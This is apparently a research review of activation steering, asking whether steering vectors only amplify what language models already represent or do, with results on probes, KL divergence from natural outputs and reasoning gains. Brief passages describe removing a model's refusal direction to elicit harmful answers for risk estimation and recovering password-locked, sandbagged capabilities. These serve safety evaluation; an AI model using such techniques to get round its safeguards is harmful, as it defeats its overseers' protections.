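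The first regime assumes that nothing can steer towards a concept the nonlinear probe cannot find at any layer. Billa did not test this. The experiments used only difference vectors, so they cannot show that every other method would fail. Billa also reports the probe's results for only five families, and in each of them the probe found most of the right answers at some layer. The experiments therefore include no concept that the probe missed at every layer.

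There is some evidence against the view that a model must already represent a concept for steering to work. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors on an arbitrary lookup table, and the vectors worked even though no model could have encoded the table beforehand. The view is consistent with this result only if the model needs to encode just the table's components, which is a much weaker claim.

Their finding that constant vectors could not yet elicit most writing systems at early training checkpoints gives more support to the view that the concept must already be represented. A cleaner test would use models like the ones Barez and colleagues describe, whose developers filtered a subject out of the training data. The experimenter would then know what was missing without relying on a probe.

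### What a failed probe can prove

A probe may find nothing because it is too weak or because it tests for the information in the wrong form. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's past tense, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each steering vector was the difference between activations on prompts with 15 worked examples and on prompts with none. Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens revealed the answer but steering failed.

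Steering succeeded where the lens failed more often than the other way around. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, steering alone in ten, the lens alone in three, and neither in one. In the most striking case, steering the base version of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens ranked that capital among the ten highest-scoring tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

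Differences in scoring may account for much of the gap that makes this look like steering towards something the model does not represent. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, whereas the lens test checks only for the answer's first token in the next position. After steering, the lens still showed the right capital for at most 7.8% of prompts. At the last layer the lens gives the model's actual output, so 7.8% and 88% are hard to reconcile unless the capital usually came a token or two later, or began with a different token from the one the test checked for.

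Nadaf then tried a nonlinear probe on the ten cases, and it recovered the answer in five of them, including the capitals. The other five are the best candidates for steering without a representation, but none of them shows that the model lacked the information. Three involve the typical colour of an object, where there are so few possible answers that a probe trained on shuffled labels also put the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time, so the test can't show whether the information is there. In the remaining two, the probe had fewer than 80 distinct words to learn from.

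A successful probe can also be misleading. Billa trained a linear classifier to tell the answers apart, and it was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. With 2,304 coordinates, such a classifier can separate almost any two groups of prompts. So whether a model "represents" a concept depends partly on how powerful a probe we allow, and the representation reading has no agreed standard for this.

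Nadaf's results show that Billa's rule does not cover every kind of vector. Nadaf's vectors usually worked best in early layers, long before any answer could be read with the lens, and when Nadaf passed them through the output matrix, the top tokens were mostly gibberish. The results probably differ because the two researchers made their vectors differently. Billa compared prompts with different answers, which gives a direction for an answer. Nadaf compared prompts with and without examples of a task, which gives a direction for the task, so later layers must already be able to work out the answer. Across tasks, steering worked best where the unsteered model was already fairly accurate (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), and Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities.

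### A represented concept that the model does not express

Even if a model must represent a concept before a vector can steer towards it, representing the concept may not be enough. The clearest evidence comes from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compares two models. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, trained only to predict text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a thinking model, made by training the same base model further to reason at length before it answers. Thinking models often backtrack, which means they drop a line of reasoning, typically with a word like "Wait", and try another.

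The researchers collected the thinking model's reasoning on 300 problems and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They ran both models on this text and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning to get a backtracking vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

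Adding the base model's vector to the thinking model increased backtracking about as much as the thinking model's own vector did, so the base model's activations contained a direction relevant to backtracking. But neither vector ever made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the further training connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

The vector did not work by directly favouring the word "wait". When the researchers passed the base model's layer-10 vector through the output matrix, it gave no significant boost to backtracking words. Vectors from later layers did boost those words but were less effective for steering. Like Nadaf's results, this suggests that Billa's rule doesn't apply to vectors that act through later computation.

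The base model's failure supports only limited conclusions. The study covers one pair of models and measures backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so it would miss a base model that changed course in other words. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, so it may represent something broader than backtracking. Other vectors may succeed where these two failed, since researchers have used steering to improve base models' performance in mathematics. The experiment does show that a vector taken from a model's own activations can produce a behaviour in a closely related model but fail to produce it in the original.

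### Which behaviours respond

If steering brings out what a model represents, it should work well for some kinds of behaviour and badly for others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
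|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. The claim about knowledge doesn't follow from their results. The same model scored 89.1 when they asked it to be a public figure, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the vectors failed to bring that knowledge out.

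The method may partly explain this result. Every vector was applied at layer 15, and steering made the text less coherent in general, with an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Lost coherence probably does more harm to imitating a particular scientist for a whole answer than to sounding outgoing.

In an earlier study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of steering differed greatly between behaviours. They steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions, and measured how quickly each model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. Many behaviours barely responded, and in several datasets steering reduced the preference for the target answer on almost half of the questions.

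The format was part of the cause. Vectors often worked better when the target answer had one label, A or B, rather than the other, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data used to make the vectors. For some behaviours, such label and wording effects explained a large share of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues offer three possible reasons why a behaviour may not steer at all: the dataset may be too small or too poor, the model may not represent the behaviour as a single direction, or the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several. In all three cases, the model could still show the behaviour.

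The two chat models also tended to agree on which behaviours steered well (rank correlation 0.77), despite differences in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that success depends mostly on the dataset. Another possible explanation, which they mention, is that the two models learned similar representations.

### Predicting failure

Later work has tried to predict which vectors will fail. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering is more reliable when the differences averaged into a contrastive vector point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may represent none of them well. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the vector.

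Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how well steering worked and the gap between the averages of their positive and negative examples. The two results are compatible because Braun's measure accounts for how spread out the examples are. A wide gap between averages is of little use if the examples on each side are so spread out that they overlap.

Researchers can also predict failure just after generation starts. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) produced 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and a wide range of steering strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). Success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method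 used to make the steering vector.

They then trained a classifier to predict the label by comparing the model's activations at the first six tokens with and without the vector. On concepts not seen in training, it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7, a score that averages performance over the three labels and has a maximum of 1. Over-steering was the easiest to predict. The classifier mislabeled 20% to 37% of successes as under-steering, so its predictions of failure are not very reliable for borderline cases.

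Steering failed most often on simple concepts, such as using emojis or writing in capitals, where it succeeded only 7% to 15% of the time. Chat models can easily do both when asked, so a failed steering vector does not show that a model lacks the ability.

### Why a failed vector does not show a missing ability

A steering vector can fail because the model lacks the ability, but also because the vector points in a poor direction, is applied at the wrong operating point, or disturbs something else the task needs. To tell these causes apart, we need independent evidence of what the model can do, which two studies provide.

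In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors for six emotions on copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply, although prompts could already get the model to express anger before then. She, Li and colleagues suggest that the model must first develop a clean linear separation between anger and other emotions. But they used the same strength and number of layers throughout, so different settings might have worked earlier.

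The other study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), looked at medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in at least six of ten samples but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. The model can therefore answer these questions, and taking the majority answer corrects every failure. A probe could also detect these failures from the activations, but only modestly well, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

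Liu tried to correct the failures with 29 configurations of five kinds of steering vector, testing them on 1,273 questions. None improved accuracy. A programming error probably doesn't explain this, because the same code did change how often the model refused requests. Liu's explanation is that the direction for these failures overlaps heavily with directions the model needs in order to answer at all. About 88% of the failure direction coincided with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers, and steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

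Liu did not try vectors trained to raise accuracy. Gröger and colleagues compared trained vectors with extracted ones and found that trained vectors can succeed where extracted ones fail. If a well-trained vector also failed at several operating points, that would be better evidence that the model lacks the ability, but still not proof. For example, steering had failed to unlock abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden behind passwords, until *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovered such abilities by editing activations in a different way.

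## How steered text compares with what the model says unaided

If the unsteered model already shows a behaviour at some low rate, as the output reading requires, a steering vector that works might make the model do the same thing more often. It might also make the model show the behaviour in ways it almost never would unaided.

### Pure amplification

Suppose an unsteered model swears in one reply out of 10,000 to a certain prompt. We could sample a billion replies and keep the 100,000 or so that contain a swear word. Steering is pure amplification if the steered model swears more often but its swearing replies follow the same distribution as those.

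Let p(y) be the probability that the unsteered model gives the reply y, let S be the set of replies that show the behaviour, and let p(S) be the base rate. The collection then follows

p(y | S) = p(y) 1[y ∈ S] / p(S)

where 1[y ∈ S] is 1 if y shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If one swearing reply is twice as likely as another without steering, it stays twice as likely with it. This is a stricter standard than the output reading, which only asks that the behaviour already occurs.

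The push can still be large. Raising the rate of swearing replies from 1 in 10,000 to 10% moves the odds from 1:9,999 to 1:9, which is about a 1,100-fold increase. The natural logarithm of that increase is 7.0, so the push is 7 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7). If the rate started at 1 in 100,000, the push would be 9.3 nats. With the 7-nat push, pure amplification multiplies the probability of every swearing reply by 1,000 and that of every other reply by about 0.9.

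Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested steering on questions with only two possible answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. Adding a contrastive vector shifted the log-odds of the persona's answer in proportion to the size of the vector, until the vector became too large. Putting examples of the persona's answers in the prompt also shifted the log-odds, and the two shifts added up. A formula that adds the two shifts predicted the model's answers at vector sizes left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98.

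The formula describes averages over many questions, and Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect varies widely between individual questions. More importantly, the model could only answer "yes" or "no", so the experiment could not have detected a change in how the model expresses the behaviour.

### Why a fixed vector rarely amplifies purely

For a single token, pure amplification means that v adds the same amount to the logit of every token that shows the behaviour and nothing to the rest. But v has at most a few thousand coordinates in most models, while the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so the logits of some unrelated tokens will usually change too. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs towards third-person verbs at a point where it would have written "maintain" or "operate". The probabilities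 of "maintains" and "operates" eventually rose, but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to". Recalculating the direction after each small step mostly avoided this, but that method no longer uses a fixed vector.

In longer texts, pure amplification also has to change the words that come before the behaviour. Suppose nine in ten of the model's swearing replies open informally, but only 1% of all its replies do. If a vector only raises the probability of swear words, 1% of replies will still open informally. So if 10% of the steered replies contain a swear word, at most one in ten of those can have an informal opening, whereas pure amplification would keep the share at nine in ten.

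The exact rule for each token a, given the text so far, is

p(a | text, S) = p(a | text) × P(S | text, a) / P(S | text)

where P(S | text) is the chance that the unsteered model will go on to show the behaviour. The fraction is large for an informal opening word and larger still for the swear word itself. Once the swear word has appeared, the fraction is 1 for every token, so the push should stop. A steering vector is the same at every position. Later layers can make its effect depend on the text, but nothing in the way a contrastive vector is made ensures that the effect follows this rule.

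### A test with a billion samples

Comparing steered text with p(y | S) requires many examples of a behaviour that the model rarely shows. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, collected them by brute force. They took 20 short prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and sampled 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a limit of 50 tokens per response. They then searched all one billion responses for seven behaviours that a simple text rule can detect:

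- an em dash
- a Chinese character
- a mention of ChatGPT
- a particular swear word
- a mention of goblins
- contrastive phrasing, such as "it's not X, it's Y"
- the same word three or more times in a row

The 21 tasks use, for each behaviour, the prompts with the lowest, median and highest base rates among those with at least 500 examples. These base rates range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The unsteered model is known to show the behaviour on every task, so the output reading holds from the start.

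Xun and colleagues call a response that shows the behaviour a hit, and a method passes a task if at least 10% of its responses are hits. They then compare the method's hits with the model's own using two forms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio of probabilities.

Forward KL starts from the model's own hits and measures how much less likely they are among the steered hits. It is high when steering misses much of what the model does unaided. Reverse KL starts from the steered hits and measures how much less likely they are among the model's own. It is high when steering produces hits that the model would hardly ever produce. Both are zero under pure amplification. (One missed response could make forward KL infinite, so the benchmark caps each response's contribution at 50 nats.)

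For steering, Xun and colleagues made contrastive vectors from responses written under instructions to show or avoid each behaviour. They tried two vectors per behaviour, each at six layers and eight sizes. They used 128 responses per setting to rank the settings by estimated reverse KL, then chose the lowest-ranked one that passed a test of the 10% threshold. This procedure favours settings that stay close to the model's own text, so a poor result is unlikely to be due to a badly chosen setting.

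### Which behaviours respond

Steering passed in all three repetitions on the 12 tasks involving em dashes, Chinese characters, swearing or repeated words, and in none on the nine involving ChatGPT, goblins or contrastive phrasing. The split by behaviour was the same when Xun and colleagues extended the test to all 108 combinations of prompt and behaviour with enough examples.

Rarity doesn't explain why steering works on some tasks and not others, because both groups include base rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Steering raised the rate in one swearing task from 1 in 56,000 to 19%, but couldn't raise the rate in one contrastive phrasing task from 1 in 160 to 10%. If steering only multiplied the base rate, the more common behaviour should have been easier to raise to 10%.

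Steering counts as failing here if it misses the threshold, even if it has some effect. On the median goblin task, steering raised the rate from 0.011% to 2.0%, about 180-fold. On the median ChatGPT task, it produced no hits in 1,024 responses, although a one-line instruction to mention ChatGPT produced hits 70% of the time. A trained vector might have done better.

Some of the successes may also depend less on the vector's direction than they seem to. Language models often become repetitive when perturbed, and a perturbed Qwen model may switch to Chinese. Steering with a random vector of the same length would be a useful control for both behaviours.

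### How far the steered text is from the model's own

Even where steering passed the threshold, its hits differed greatly from the ones the model produces by chance. The table gives forward and reverse KL, in nats, for five tasks from Xun and colleagues' examples. The fixed instruction asks for the behaviour. The selected prompt is the best of 1,024 that another model wrote for the task. Fine-tuning trains the model on its own hits.

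| Task | Base rate | Steering | Fixed instruction | Selected prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 1 in 40 | 10.3 / 10.7 | 10.6 / 12.0 | 11.2 / 16.0 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Goblins | 1 in 9,000 | failed | 10.1 / 18.2 | 8.3 / 11.2 | 2.3 / 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | 1 in 20,000 | failed | 22.0 / 25.6 | 18.2 / 8.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| Swearing, first prompt | 1 in 18,000 | 50.0 / 47.3 | 16.3 / 23.1 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 3.1 / 4.3 |
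| Swearing, second prompt | 1 in 56,000 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 19.8 / 23.8 | 20.8 / 18.7 | 6.7 / 6.6 |

A reverse KL of 10.7 nats means that a typical steered hit is about 44,000 times less likely among the model's own hits than among steered ones. At 47.3 nats, the factor is more than 10^20. Spread over a 50-token response, however, 47.3 nats is just under one nat per token, so each token is on average about 2.6 times as likely in a steered hit as in one of the model's own.

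The first swearing prompt asks what "get sandbagged" means. When the unsteered model swears in its reply, it still explains the phrase, for instance by comparing it to a ruder expression. In the steered samples, the swear word appears in a string of broken words that explains nothing. The steered em dash example, by contrast, is a readable but odd review of *The Old Man and the Sea*. The unsteered model's reviews are odd too, so a reader might not notice the 10-nat gap.

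Like steering, prompting does not purely amplify what the model already does. One of the prompts for the em dash task asked for dashes around section headings, and the model followed that template instead of using dashes as it normally would. But on swearing, prompting kept the model much closer to its own way of swearing than steering did, with about half the reverse KL.

Fine-tuning came closest on most measures, but it needed far more runs of the model. On the first swearing prompt, it took about 3.7 million runs, mostly to find enough natural examples to train on, while steering took about 33,000 and selecting a prompt took about 19,000. Averaged over the 21 tasks, fine-tuning matched the other methods only after about a million runs.

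Pure amplification does not require changing the model's weights. Xun and colleagues also tested a method that freezes the model and trains a small network to adjust its next-token scores according to the text so far. On the em dash task, this method reached 2.2 and 1.9 nats. It helped that the adjustment varied with the text and was learned from samples of the behaviour. The benchmark did not include a fixed vector trained on the model's own hits. Testing one would show how much of the distance comes from using a fixed vector and how much from building it out of contrasting examples.

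The 10% threshold also affects the results, because a stronger push distorts the text more. When Xun and colleagues lowered it to 1%, the average forward KL of fine-tuning (on a smaller budget than in the table) fell from 10.0 to 4.6 nats. A lower threshold would probably bring steered text closer to the model's own text too.

Even when a behaviour is present in the unsteered model and responds to steering, steering can produce a version of it that the model would almost never have written unaided. This contradicts the claim that steering only makes existing outputs more frequent. It does not show that steering adds abilities, since on the swearing tasks the model lost its ability to write a sensible answer and gained no new ability. If someone steers a model to preview how it might misbehave, the real misbehaviour may look quite different.

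### Larger models

Xun and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with one prompt and two behaviours for each model. The prompt was a question about how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. Writing Chinese characters is the only behaviour they tested with this prompt in all three models. The third column is calculated from the base rates.

| Model | Base rate | Push to reach 10% (nats) | Reverse KL, steering | Reverse KL, instruction |
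|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.88% | 2.5 | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.26% | 3.8 | 14.8 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.009% | 7.1 | 37.5 | 88.2 |

The fourth column shows steered text moving further from the model's own as models grow, but model size may not be the cause. The base rate falls from row to row, so each larger model had to be steered more strongly. Gemma's reverse KL is more than twice that of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, although Gemma is only slightly larger. Gemma also comes from a different developer with different training data, and the researchers could make only one of the two kinds of vector for it.

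The plain instruction's reverse KL also grew, and steering's stayed at roughly half of it (50%, 53% and 43%), so whatever drives the increase affects both methods. On contrastive phrasing, steering had a higher reverse KL than the instruction on both Qwen models, so which method has the lower value depends on the behaviour. The data cannot isolate the effect of model size, because there are only two larger models and one shared prompt, and the base rates differ.

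They do show that the gap isn't limited to very small models, and a different kind of experiment supports this. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28. These averages lie on a curve in the order of the week, with Sunday next to Monday. They then moved the model's activations from one day to another and recorded the probability it gave each day.

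Moving in a straight line, as a growing multiple of a contrastive vector does, cut across the inside of the curve. Probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle some went to unrelated tokens. The curved path passed through the days in order. Across days, months, letters and ages, the straight path took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from its natural ones as the curved path did. Because both paths start and end at the same points, this difference comes from the route.

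### Estimating rare outputs from steered samples

Researchers can use text from a steered model to estimate how often the unsteered model does something, if they weight each sample correctly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmful answers. It samples from a model steered to give them more often, then weights each harmful answer y by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. An answer that steering made 1,000 times more likely gets a weight of 1/1,000. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers.

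Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They added contrastive vectors for sycophancy and hallucination. For harmful requests, they removed part of the activation direction linked to refusal, which changes each activation by a different amount.

The estimated base rate also depends on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, an increase of about 15 nats. Many of the harmful behaviours also appeared only with repeated sampling. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer within 10,000 samples.

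Pure amplification would give exactly p(y | S), the ideal distribution to sample from. Angell and colleagues found that stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the steered model further from the original. They therefore blend the two models' next-token probabilities, or steer only the first part of an answer and let the original model finish it. Xun and colleagues found that blending probabilities this way brought every method they tried it on, including steering, closer to the model's own text.

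Without blending, steering can stop saving samples. Xun and colleagues cite a rule that an accurate estimate needs about e^KL divided by the hit rate in samples, where KL is the forward divergence. Steering on the em dash task has a forward KL of 10.3 nats and a hit rate of 19%, so it would need roughly 156,000 samples, even though the unsteered model produces an em dash once every 40 responses.

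With too few samples from the steered model, the estimate of how often the unsteered model shows a behaviour usually comes out too low, because the steered model seldom produces the answers that make up most of that rate. This error is serious in a test of whether steering adds anything new, since it would make a behaviour the model already had look as if the vector had supplied it.

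## Steering base models to reason

On the performance reading, a steered model solves nothing that the unsteered model could not solve with many samples or its best prompt. Researchers have tested this most often on mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers and blind guesses rarely succeed. In most of the tests, they start from a base model and measure whether steering vectors can make it reason as well as a model with further training. The vectors often close most of the gap. Whether they add an ability depends on how good the base model was without them, which is hard to measure.

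### Vectors trained without a target

One early result came from a method that was not aimed at reasoning. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) added a vector of fixed length at an early layer and trained it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They trained it without a target behaviour or correct answers, then read what the steered model wrote.

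One test used the base version of Qwen-1.8B and a single prompt. The prompt gave a solved problem (a = 6 + 2, b = 3 + 7, what is a × b?) with only the final answer, 80, followed by a similar question. The example encourages the model to answer at once, and without steering it got 11% of such problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, 7 made the model work step by step, and one vector raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers. The steered text could be messy. In one case, the model first guessed 80, the answer from the example, then worked through the sums and reached the correct answer, 99.

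This is good evidence of amplification, because the vectors were never trained on a correct answer. But 11% is a poor measure of what the model could do without the vectors, because the prompt discouraged it from writing out its working. A worked example might have raised the score just as much.

### Vectors trained on correct answers

Sinii and colleagues trained one steering vector per layer, with a reward for each correct answer. They used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For comparison, they used the same rewards to train LoRA matrices and, separately, all of the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight samples per problem, when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

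| Dataset | Model | Unsteered | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
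| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

In every row, the vectors achieved at least 80% of the gain from training all the weights. They also worked on datasets they were not trained on, so they were not simply storing answers. Vectors trained only on GSM8K brought Llama-3.1-8B to 22.8% on MATH, slightly above the result for vectors trained on MATH itself.

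Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning skills that the base model already has. This conclusion depends on their working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify what the model can already do.

But the scores cannot support the assumption, because a vector that added a new skill would also raise them. Sinii and colleagues nevertheless write that, given the assumption, the table is "direct evidence for that view", which is circular as an answer to whether vectors only amplify.

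Even without the assumption, the experiment shows that one constant change per layer is enough to produce most of the gain. But that change could create a new general procedure, for example by making existing mechanisms work in a combination the model never used before. To show that the skill was already there, we need evidence about the base model that does not involve steering.

### How good was the base model?

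In the first row of the table, Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 0.6% of GSM8K without steering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.9% for the same model on the same benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives 1.1% and the paper gives 45.6%.

The two groups tested the models differently. Sinii and colleagues sampled each token at random according to its probability, and counted an answer only if the model put it inside "\boxed{}", a math typesetting command. Venhoff and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer prompt and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each answer was correct. A base model that works out the right number but does not put it in a box fails the first test and passes the second.

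If we use Venhoff and colleagues' scores for the unsteered models as the baseline, the gain from Sinii and colleagues' vectors on GSM8K shrinks from 73 points to 22 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 69 points to 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gain on MATH disappears, because Venhoff and colleagues measured 32.3% for the unsteered model, while Sinii and colleagues measured 22.1% with vectors and 27.4% after training all the weights.

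These comparisons mix two ways of scoring. The steered models would probably also have scored higher with greedy decoding and a more lenient judge, so the true gains may be larger than 22 and 25 points. Even so, much of the rise from near zero probably comes from learning to finish an answer in the expected format.

Sampling alone makes a large difference to accuracy. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues tested the unsteered models with and without sampling and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

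| Model | Unsteered, sampled | Unsteered, greedy | Vectors, sampled | All weights, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors raise the Llama model's score by 14 points over the sampled baseline but only 4 over the greedy one. This suggests that the vectors partly learn to make the model's choice of tokens less random, which a user can also do by lowering the sampling temperature.

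### What the vectors do at each layer

To find out how the vectors work, Sinii and colleagues also trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer of these two models. A vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret because it feeds directly into the readout and can only amplify.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector still closed just over half of the gap between the sampled base model and full training. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The equivalent word for Llama was "Step", and the effect was smaller. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector continues to affect the output after the first word.

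The performance reading is correct for this part of the gain, since adding one word to the prompt has most of the vector's effect.

A vector one layer earlier did better. In the Qwen model, it left the attention pattern almost unchanged and acted mainly through the MLP, as expected from the algebra of a constant vector. It made the model more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", and to begin a new line or a comment in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that such changes may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

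The best single vectors were in the middle layers, where one brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 40.1%, close to the 43.8% from full training. Sinii and colleagues have not worked out how these vectors act. If any vector combines existing mechanisms in a new way, it is most likely one of these, because many later layers still process the change it makes. Vectors at different layers also seem to do different things. By the time an early vector's effect reaches a later layer, its direction has almost nothing in common with that of the vector trained there.

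Vectors trained on one model often worked in a related one. Vectors trained on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. So the two models share the relevant directions, but this doesn't show that the vectors only amplify existing skills, because a vector that added a skill could transfer just as well.

### One feature at the first token

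A much smaller intervention can also trigger step-by-step reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models GSM8K questions with two kinds of prompt, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between the prompts. They then steered with each of these features individually and kept those that helped. In the main test, they raised the chosen feature only while the model produced its first token.

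The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |

Steering greatly outperformed the direct prompt but never clearly beat a simple request to reason step by step, as the performance reading predicts. These models had been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment does not show that base models have the same trigger.

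The chosen features seem to do more than make answers longer. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B while asking for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, though the answers stayed about as long. Suppressing 25 unrelated features would show how much of that fall came from general damage to the model.

The comparison with a contrastive vector is another reason not to conclude too much from a failure. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the contrastive vector, which is the average difference between the two prompts' activations, raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 16.2%, while the single feature raised it to 74.0%.

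On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, steering did not consistently improve scores. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help either. With that prompt, five of the six scored below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because a length limit cut many answers short. The GPQA results are therefore weak evidence about what steering can do on harder questions.

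### Many samples from the base model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities by comparing their pass@k before and after training. Their mathematics experiments covered models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K and MATH, much like one of Sinii and colleagues' models.

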